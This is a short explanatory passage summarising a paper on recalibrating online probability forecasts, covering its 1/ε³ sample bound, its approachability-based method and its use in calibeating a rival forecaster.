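Sometimes a forecaster has good predictions from another source and only wants to make them calibrated. For instance, a neural network may have a low squared loss even though its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* gives an algorithm that takes such a prediction each day and outputs a calibrated one. After about 1/ε³ days, it keeps the expected K_T below ε and raises the expected Brier score by at most ε². Earlier methods from 2017 and 2024 needed about 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε⁴ days, respectively.

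For ε = 0.01, after about a million days (ignoring constants), the new forecasts would have an expected K_T of at most 0.01 and a Brier score at most 0.0001 above the original one. The algorithm treats calibration and the increase in loss as two targets in a version of Blackwell's approachability game. It weights them by past performance, then randomises each day's forecast to keep their weighted total small whatever the weather. It puts more of the initial error from learning the weights on the calibration target, because the limit on the increase in loss is stricter.

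The algorithm also lets a calibrated forecaster calibeat a rival in fewer days. If the rival uses about 1/ε different forecasts and the forecaster keeps a separate list of 1/ε forecasts for each, there are about 1/ε² bins, and reducing the squared error to ε² takes about 1/ε⁴ days. The forecaster can instead calibeat the rival with the simple rule and then recalibrate the result. Each stage takes about 1/ε³ days, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the two stages can run at the same time. For ε = 0.01, this reduces the time from about 100 million days to about one million.
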